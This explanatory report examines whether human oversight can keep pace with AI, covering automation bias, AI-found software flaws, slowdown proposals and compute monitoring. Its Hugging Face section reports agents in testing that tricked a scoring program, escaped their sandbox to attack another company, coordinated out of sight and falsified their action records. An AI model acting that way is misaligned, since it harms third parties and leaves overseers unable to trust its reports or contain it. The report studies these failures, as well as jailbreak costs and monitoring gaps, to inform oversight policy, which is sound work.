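If developers' safety teams adopt new tools in weeks and regulators take years, more of the effective oversight will happen inside the companies. That oversight might be very good, but outsiders would have few ways to check it independently. Governments could reduce this problem by giving a specialist body such as AISI faster purchasing rules and early access to models, without asking every court and ministry to move as fast.

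### Losing the ability to check

People who rely on AI may get worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies at four centres in Poland, where doctors began using an AI tool that points out possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it.

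The study compared the three months before the tool arrived with the three months after, and something else could have changed between them. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Even with the tool, doctors found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before it arrived. This suggests the patients or working conditions had changed, though it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The doctors were experienced, so any loss of skill was surprisingly quick.

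Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, has stronger experimental support. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. In older flight-simulator studies described by the World Economic Forum, pilots erred about 55 per cent of the time in some situations where they had the information to catch the machine's mistake.

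Expertise therefore reduces automation bias without removing it. An institution would need to preserve its experts' skills and give them a reason to disagree with the AI, for example by making them record their own answer before they see the AI's. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot.

Even overseers who kept all their old skills through practice could be unable to assess a much stronger system. Chess players remained excellent after engines overtook them, but they stopped being useful judges of an engine's moves. Overseers who stayed in practice could at least recognise some obvious failures and carry on with essential work if they had to turn the system off.

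### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions might stop serving people even if their staff remained skilled. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have trouble ruling people who refuse to cooperate.

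If AI could do most of this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people. Each step might seem sensible. A company might replace its staff because its competitors had, and a government might automate its offices to save money. But companies with few human workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suited them, and a government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies might pay less attention to voters. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence permanently in this way without any AI system rebelling or any group seizing power.

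Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent. Some governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes have been less accountable to their citizens. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because it already had strong democratic institutions.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that he doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system follow the intentions of the people it worked for. In his view, people could then ask their own AI systems to warn them that they were losing power and to help them resist. His reply is persuasive if every citizen has a capable system that follows their intentions. But if the most capable systems work for a few companies and ministries, they could follow those organizations' intentions perfectly and still leave everyone else with less influence.

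Another objection is that governments already look after many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners. But pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Pensioners would be less secure if nobody's work or cooperation mattered. Still, people would begin with votes, property and legal rights, which can last long after the conditions that produced them. Constitutions change slowly, which is usually a weakness in a race with AI but would help people keep those protections.

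Kulveit and colleagues have identified a serious weakness in oversight by AI, but they have not shown that disempowerment is likely. The lesson for overseers is that an AI-run regulator could enforce its rules flawlessly even after the public has lost the power to change them.

### Keeping pace when AI does most of the overseeing

Carlsmith uses the term "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that automated alignment research is safe and good. Short of that point, he suggests, people could examine the research as it proceeds and step in only when they find a problem. The research would not have to wait for them, so Amdahl's limit would no longer apply to its speed.

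Random checks could make this manageable. If an AI overseer gets 1 per cent of its decisions wrong, people who examine 300 random decisions have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. They need about 300 whether the overseer makes a hundred thousand decisions a year or a hundred million, so for this kind of check, human oversight would not have to grow with the amount of AI activity.

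Sampling works badly for rare disasters. If one decision in a million is wrong, people would have to examine about three million to have a 95% chance of encountering a mistake. They would also have to recognise it, which is the problem that debate and similar methods are supposed to solve. People could instead plant serious faults and measure how many the AI overseer detects, though planted faults may be easier to find than faults that a system is trying to hide.

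People would also have to be able to act on what they found. Shareholders cannot audit a multinational company themselves, but they can dismiss its auditors and appoint others. Human institutions could reasonably claim to be keeping pace if they set the standards, could reliably tell when an AI overseer was failing, and could replace it before the failure became irreversible. The replacement would need to come from a different developer or work differently, or it might repeat the same mistakes.

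An institution could test whether its people are still able to replace its AI overseer by suspending the overseer for a week. Work might slow severely, because people would have to stop or restrict any system they couldn't supervise themselves. If they couldn't do that even for a week, they would have little practical ability to replace the overseer, even with the formal authority to do so.

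## Cybersecurity as a race already under way

Computer security is the clearest current test of whether people can keep up with AI, because attackers and defenders both use frontier models and some of the results can be counted. In 2026, AI made software flaws much easier to find, but people did not get nearly as much faster at checking and repairing them. OpenAI had a similar problem when its agents attacked another company in July. Its staff had noticed warning signs weeks earlier but had not recognised how serious they were.

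### From discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, perhaps to read private data or take over a computer. Someone has to find the flaw, check that it is real and report it privately to the software's maintainers, who then write and release a repair, called a patch. Users remain exposed until they install the patch.

Someone who finds a software flaw traditionally keeps the details secret for about 90 days to give the maintainers time to fix it. This works only if nobody else finds the same flaw in the meantime. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. With that many people reporting the flaw, some attackers had probably found it too.

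A patch also shows attackers which part of the program was faulty. Experts used to need days to turn that information into an attack, but Anand did it in under an hour with a language model's help. Users' delays in installing patches have therefore become more dangerous.

AI can speed up the search for software flaws and often suggest a patch. People still have to decide whether a report is right and whether the patch will break something else. A hospital may also need to test an update before installing it on machines it cannot switch off.

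### What AI found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. With the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

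Anthropic also used its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) copied an early set to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
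| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws not known to be patched roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports.

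The true position is probably somewhat better, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, many of the reports were recent, and some were wrong. But there is also a backlog of possible flaws that maintainers haven't heard about yet. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic calls this human review the bottleneck. Several maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

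Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these customers not having to work through volunteers. The two sets of flaws may not be equally serious, so the comparison is rough.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is much less impressed. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, well below the dashboard's 629. The ledger gained 15 fixes and 1,668 duplicates between early September and early November. Garrity also tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two.

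The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and another six described real but minor ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The security firms had judged 94 per cent of the flaws they checked to be real, so quality seems to vary a lot between projects or between checked and unchecked reports.

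Garrity is right that a count of possible flaws is a poor measure of danger. His figure of two in 442 is reassuring, although published flaws often have a patch already and attackers may be using others that nobody has noticed. But his criticism makes the shortage of human reviewers look worse, because false reports also take up maintainers' time and AI can produce a great many of them.

### How fast the attackers' tools improve

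AISI tracks the time horizons of frontier models on cybersecurity tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether they belong to a new, faster one.

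If the doubling time falls from eight months to 4.7, horizons grow almost sixfold in a year instead of almost threefold. The exact figure is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time, so the test could not measure how far its abilities extended beyond them.

AISI also tests models on longer simulated attacks against small company networks. A later version of Mythos completed one simulation in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. These networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them, so a well-run company should be harder to attack.

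Two of the leading groups that look for flaws have responded by shortening their disclosure deadlines. From February 2027, Google's Project Zero will publish the details of a flaw 60 days after reporting it, and from January 2028 after 30 days, whether or not a patch exists. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

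If each doubling of the horizon counts as one step of capability, the pace rose by a factor of 1.7 between AISI's two estimates. By the chase formula, defenders who took 90 days to respond would have to cut that to about 53 days to keep the gap from widening. Cutting it to 30 days would more than offset the faster pace, at least until a new model exceeded the trend again.

But a deadline does not guarantee a timely fix. A company that fears bad publicity might hire more engineers, while a volunteer with a full-time job may miss the deadline, and publishing the flaw would then help attackers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Software companies also worried that they would have to fix Project Zero's discoveries before more serious flaws reported by others.

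Anthropic's policy allows for some of this. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, and Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. This seems sensible, but attackers will not wait for maintainers to catch up.

### When more effort helps defenders

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how the offence-defence balance changes when attackers and defenders both invest more. They argued that in some contests, such as the search for software flaws, extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

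A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. Defenders immediately repair whatever they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they have found and defenders have missed:

usable flaws = 100p(1 − p)

If a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each independently find 10 per cent of them, attackers have about nine to use that defenders have missed. If each side finds half, attackers have 25. If each finds 90 per cent, attackers are back to about nine, because defenders have found nearly everything too.

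The 2026 figures suggest that the assumption about repair matters most. Suppose defenders repair only a share, r, of what they find before attackers can use it. This addition is not from Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper, but it changes the formula to

usable flaws = 100p(1 − rp)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair half | Defenders repair 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
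| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |

If attackers and defenders each find a share p of the flaws, and defenders repair a share r of those they find, the number of flaws attackers can use peaks when p = 1/(2r). If defenders repair less than half of what they find, the number never peaks, because each side would have to find more than 100 per cent of the flaws. Better searching then keeps helping attackers more than defenders, even if both sides have the same tools.

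Mozilla is close to the first column because it fixed the 271 flaws it found, while open-source maintainers look closer to the last. The 12 per cent on Anthropic's dashboard is not quite the same as r, because maintainers may still patch many of the other flaws before anyone attacks. The formula also exaggerates the danger because it counts every flaw an attacker finds as useful, when many are too minor or too difficult to exploit.

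Defenders have another advantage that the formula leaves out. A software company can search its code for flaws before release, when attackers cannot yet see it. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer eventually, after a dangerous period in which developers find old flaws faster than they repair them. But AI also helps programmers write far more code, so new flaws may keep appearing.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful long-run result therefore seems plausible for a browser whose maker can search every version for flaws and update it automatically, but much less convincing for volunteer projects and old equipment. Funding maintainers or automatic updates could now do more for defence than developing a better way to find flaws.

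### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 while the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Their main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several occasions when staff could have acted sooner.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. An internal team sees some of this. |
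| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity puts an internal service out of action. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and add new restrictions. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet again. |
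| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins to contain it. |

Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack. It disclosed this publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the attack.

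OpenAI detected suspicious activity eight days after the break-in began. Containment came in July, about eight weeks after the first observation in May. For most of those eight weeks, the company had some evidence that its agents were communicating or getting past their limits. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance in early July. The main problem was interpreting the evidence and deciding what to do. Once staff understood the evidence, they began containment within a day.

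METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best outside account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests, so most apparently took no part.

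Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They worked together to trick the program that scored the test, and the attack on Hugging Face began with an effort to learn how that program worked. Several agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified the record of their actions, though only in small ways. An overseer who treated the transcripts as a complete account could have missed something important.

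The investigation also shows how hard it is to check the work of so many agents. A person reading one message every ten seconds would need almost five working weeks to read 70,000. METR had to use AI agents for much of its analysis, although it considered them often unreliable, and it could not look at everything. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR said it had been open about any important removals.

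OpenAI reports that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It did not run that monitoring in the tests, where it turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. If OpenAI is right, its existing tools could still have caught this behaviour, despite the agents' capabilities. However, OpenAI supervised the agents least when they were practising attacks.

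More monitoring alone would not have been enough, because a monitor had already raised an alert on 27 June and people decided to continue. An automatic rule that suspended any test after an unauthorised connection, like a stock exchange's circuit breaker, might have stopped the agents sooner. It would also have interrupted some harmless tests, but that is reasonable when an agent might attack another company.

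### How strong are the safeguards?

Developers also try to stop people from using models for attacks. They train models to refuse dangerous requests and use other programs to block harmful answers. They have made some progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later.

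That is a large improvement, but seven hours is not long for a determined group. GPT-5.5 came later, and AISI jailbroke it in six hours. This suggests that newer safeguards are not always harder to defeat, although it does not show that progress had stopped, because the kinds of misuse may not be the same.

Safeguards also differ widely between developers. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, compared the safeguards of four models. Two held, and the other two failed for under $300 each. Averaging the four results would be misleading because an attacker can choose the model that is easiest to misuse.

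Protection against an AI-enabled cyberattack depends on the weakest safeguards among the developers whose models can carry it out. If only one company has a model capable of a difficult attack, that company's safeguards matter most, but they protect much less once a careless rival has an equally capable model.

This makes strong safeguards and restricted releases mainly a way to gain time. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. At three patches a day, open-source maintainers would fix about 600 to 1,200 flaws in that time, but by November they had more than 4,000 waiting. Organisations that could repair their own software probably benefited much more from the delay.

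Extra time is still valuable. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can close an attacker's account or improve a safeguard that has failed, but it cannot do this for copies that people have downloaded. Even a safeguard that experts can defeat may stop someone who is merely curious or unskilled.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders, because a request to find a flaw may look the same whether the person wants to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic has responded by letting approved security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions, but it then has to decide whom to trust and prevent attackers from stealing those professionals' access.

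These safeguards against misuse would not necessarily stop a misaligned agent that had no malicious user. In the Hugging Face attack, the dangerous system was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A regulator that compared only the safeguards on public products would have missed it.

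## What slowing AI development would change

Slower AI development would give overseers time, much as restricting access to Mythos gave some software companies time to fix flaws in their software. In the chase formula, halving the pace of AI development narrows the gap as much as halving the response time. For a court or legislature that cannot safely work much faster, a slower pace may be the only realistic way to keep up.

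A temporary pause helps oversight less than a lasting slowdown. In the earlier example, AI gains 15 points a year, and an overseer that needs a year to notice a change and a year to act on it stays 30 points behind. If development stops for a year, the overseer keeps improving and the gap falls to 15 points. Once development resumes at the old pace, the gap widens to about 21 points after one year and 29 after three. If the pace halves permanently instead, the gap settles at 15 points.

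A pause can have a lasting effect if overseers use it to shorten their response time. If this overseer learned to respond in one year instead of two, it could stay about 15 points behind after development resumed. The calculation also assumes that capability does not advance during the pause. If a developer stops training models but its researchers keep finding better methods, the next training run could recover much of the lost year's progress at once.

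### Four ways to slow down

People who call for slower AI development want different things. A pause temporarily stops some kind of work. A cap restricts one activity, such as using AI to do AI research, and lets the rest continue. Release conditions allow a developer to build a model but require tests or safeguards before customers can use it. Under a negotiated pace, several developers or governments agree on how fast capability may grow, perhaps by requiring better safeguards at each step.

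Release conditions do the least to slow development, and they miss dangers that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could sabotage its successor inside the company long before either is released. Testing finished models could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. In June 2026, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. By November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

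Amodei's November plan includes a cap on automated AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait may grow. He suggested that legislation set the wait at 60 to 90 days.

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each new model with help from the last. A 14-day wait before using each new model would make the cycle about 12 per cent longer, and a 90-day wait would make it 75 per cent longer. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. A developer might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each too minor to count as a new model. If Kane's cycle holds here, developers would look hard for such exceptions.

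### From one company's policy to a presidential accord

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead.

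An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, the same month as the Hugging Face attack. Over the following months, both leading developers halted some of their work.

| Developer | Work it stopped | Reason or preceding incident | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
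| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | The main training run for its next model | A wish to improve security and alignment first | At least six weeks |

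On 12 September, Amodei (2026) echoed the letter's title in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that he feared a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law hindered this. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

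On 25 September, after a summit with President Xi, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither limits how fast anyone can develop AI. Three days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision withheld a product, but OpenAI could still learn from the model internally.

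On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary and does not limit the pace of AI development.

Both developers are still competing. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report, notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it announced the training delay.

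### Are the evaluators inside yet?

Anthropic gives METR, an outside evaluator, much of the access an employee has. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thought the removals were justified. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish.

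OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements gave them less than employee-level access.

Access also does not give evaluators the power to stop anything. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Amodei's November proposals would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

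### Supporters and opponents

Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both backed Amodei's September essay, but Musk doubted that research itself would slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to help overseers if the main danger came from models that developers used internally.

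In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than their company had before. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could be raised as safeguards improved, because they think even a system that follows human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

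President Trump rejected a slowdown, claiming that it would give China an advantage. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. But Trump signed the accord and agreed to the dialogue with China, so he seems to object to limits on speed rather than to every form of coordination.

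Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told CBS News that the United States should move "as fast as we can" but that companies should not release unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Weeks earlier, he had said that developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers use for training, so it would lose business in a long slowdown.

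Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made the most detailed case against a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each developer has its own reasons to take the time it needs, because customers will not want AI agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their models cause. Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and "didn't call for everyone else to do this" first, he wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026).

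The Muse delay shows that competition does not rule out caution. But Zuckerberg's incentives work best for harms that customers notice and courts can compensate. Hugging Face was not a customer of the agents that attacked it, and no company could pay damages for a permanent loss of control.

Other critics think pacing is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The head of the US competition regulator warned the public to be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law, according to Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI* (2026).

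These suspicions are reasonable, and they support legislation, which Amodei also wants. They are a weaker reason to reject any slowdown, because a proposal can benefit Anthropic and still be right.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models why developers might take more risk than any of them would like. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

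A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster for a team when e = 1, but when e = 0 the team does not care who wins and has no reason to cut corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. With n teams, the level of safety at which no team gains by changing its own choice is

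s = m/(ne)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams means less safety, because each is less likely to win and so gives up less by taking a risk with its own project.

If all the teams know one another's abilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team:

s = lead/e

again up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is total and the lead is 0.1, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 could lose to a rival that chose just under 0.4. The leader has to cut its own safety to 0.1 before the rival has nothing to gain by undercutting it. Extra teams make this worse by shrinking the typical lead.

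The table gives the average chance of a safe outcome when m = 1, calculated from these formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's ability is known | Everyone's ability is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 33% |

In this model, information is harmful because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This raises a concern about OpenAI's proposal that developers publish a shared measure of progress. But the model covers only knowledge of teams' abilities, and leaves out agreements, regulators and any way to check a rival's safety before the race ends. If an outside body could enforce a minimum level of safety, developers would have to meet it even if they knew exactly how close their rivals were.

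The model is also bleaker than reality because it assumes that there is a single winner, that each team chooses its level of safety only once, and that all safety work slows a team down. In practice, a developer can lead for a few months and then fall behind, and some safety work makes a product better, as Zuckerberg says. The model is also sensitive to m. If m were 2 instead of 1, two bitter rivals who knew neither their own ability nor each other's would choose complete safety, because differences in ability would matter more than anything they could gain by reducing safety.

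### How long could one developer wait?

The most common objection to slowing AI development is that rivals will catch up. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In early 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023.

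These figures suggest that a leading developer could pause for several weeks, but not for a year, without being overtaken by open-weight models. Another leading developer might overtake it even during a pause of several weeks. Averages also hide differences between tasks, and benchmark scores may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are in real use. Followers learn partly from leaders' published methods and model outputs, so they might also slow somewhat if the leaders did.

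Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If that point were two years away at the current pace, developers would have to slow by a third to gain one year and by half to gain two. OpenAI's two halts in training lasted 25 days in total, and neither stopped all the company's work. A delay of a year or two would need an agreement among the leading developers, and probably with China.

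Amodei would rather slow China by other means in the meantime. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that he supports three American bills on chips and thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees about the lead, but argues that if rivalry with China is the main objection to a pause, Amodei should say whether he would support one that included China. His answer would show how much of his opposition rests on competition and how much on the benefits of AI.

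### What computing power can reveal

An agreement to slow down would need a way to detect violations. Large training runs are the easiest thing to check because they need so many chips. A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a developer would need about 32,000 chips and about 45 megawatts of electricity to complete 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in 90 days. Satellites, power companies and chip suppliers could help to find a site of that size. A run of 10^24 operations would need only about 320 chips and half a megawatt, and could fit in an ordinary building.

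Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would check the snapshots against it. If a developer used 3,200 of its 100,000 registered chips for a secret run, inspectors who examined 100 chips at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one used in that run.

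Inspections can enforce a slowdown only on chips that inspectors know about. A government could hide a stockpile of chips or divide a training run among several small sites, though slow connections between the sites would make training less efficient. Countries might also refuse inspections that could expose military secrets or the design of their models.

Over time, better methods would weaken any limit on computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in two years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and eventually watch a great many ordinary businesses.

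Chip monitoring would also miss much of what Amodei wants to slow, since faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. An AI agent that designs a better training method uses the same chips in much the same way as one that writes software for a customer. Inspectors could not enforce a 14-day wait from outside, because they would have to know which model was doing the work and why. Embedded evaluators might be able to learn this by reading internal records and talking to staff.

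OpenAI proposes to measure progress directly through perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Perplexity is conveniently a single number, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that it is hard to compare between developers and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them.

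A workable agreement would probably use chip monitoring to find large undeclared projects and evaluators to examine declared ones. Together they could detect a major developer that broke its promises. They would be much less likely to detect a small secret project that used efficient methods, and such projects would become more common each year.

### The price of waiting

Delay would also postpone whatever good AI can do. Amodei takes this seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

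About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, so that delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that a year would barely reduce it, should still oppose the delay. The comparison therefore depends less on how good AI could be than on what people would do with the extra time.

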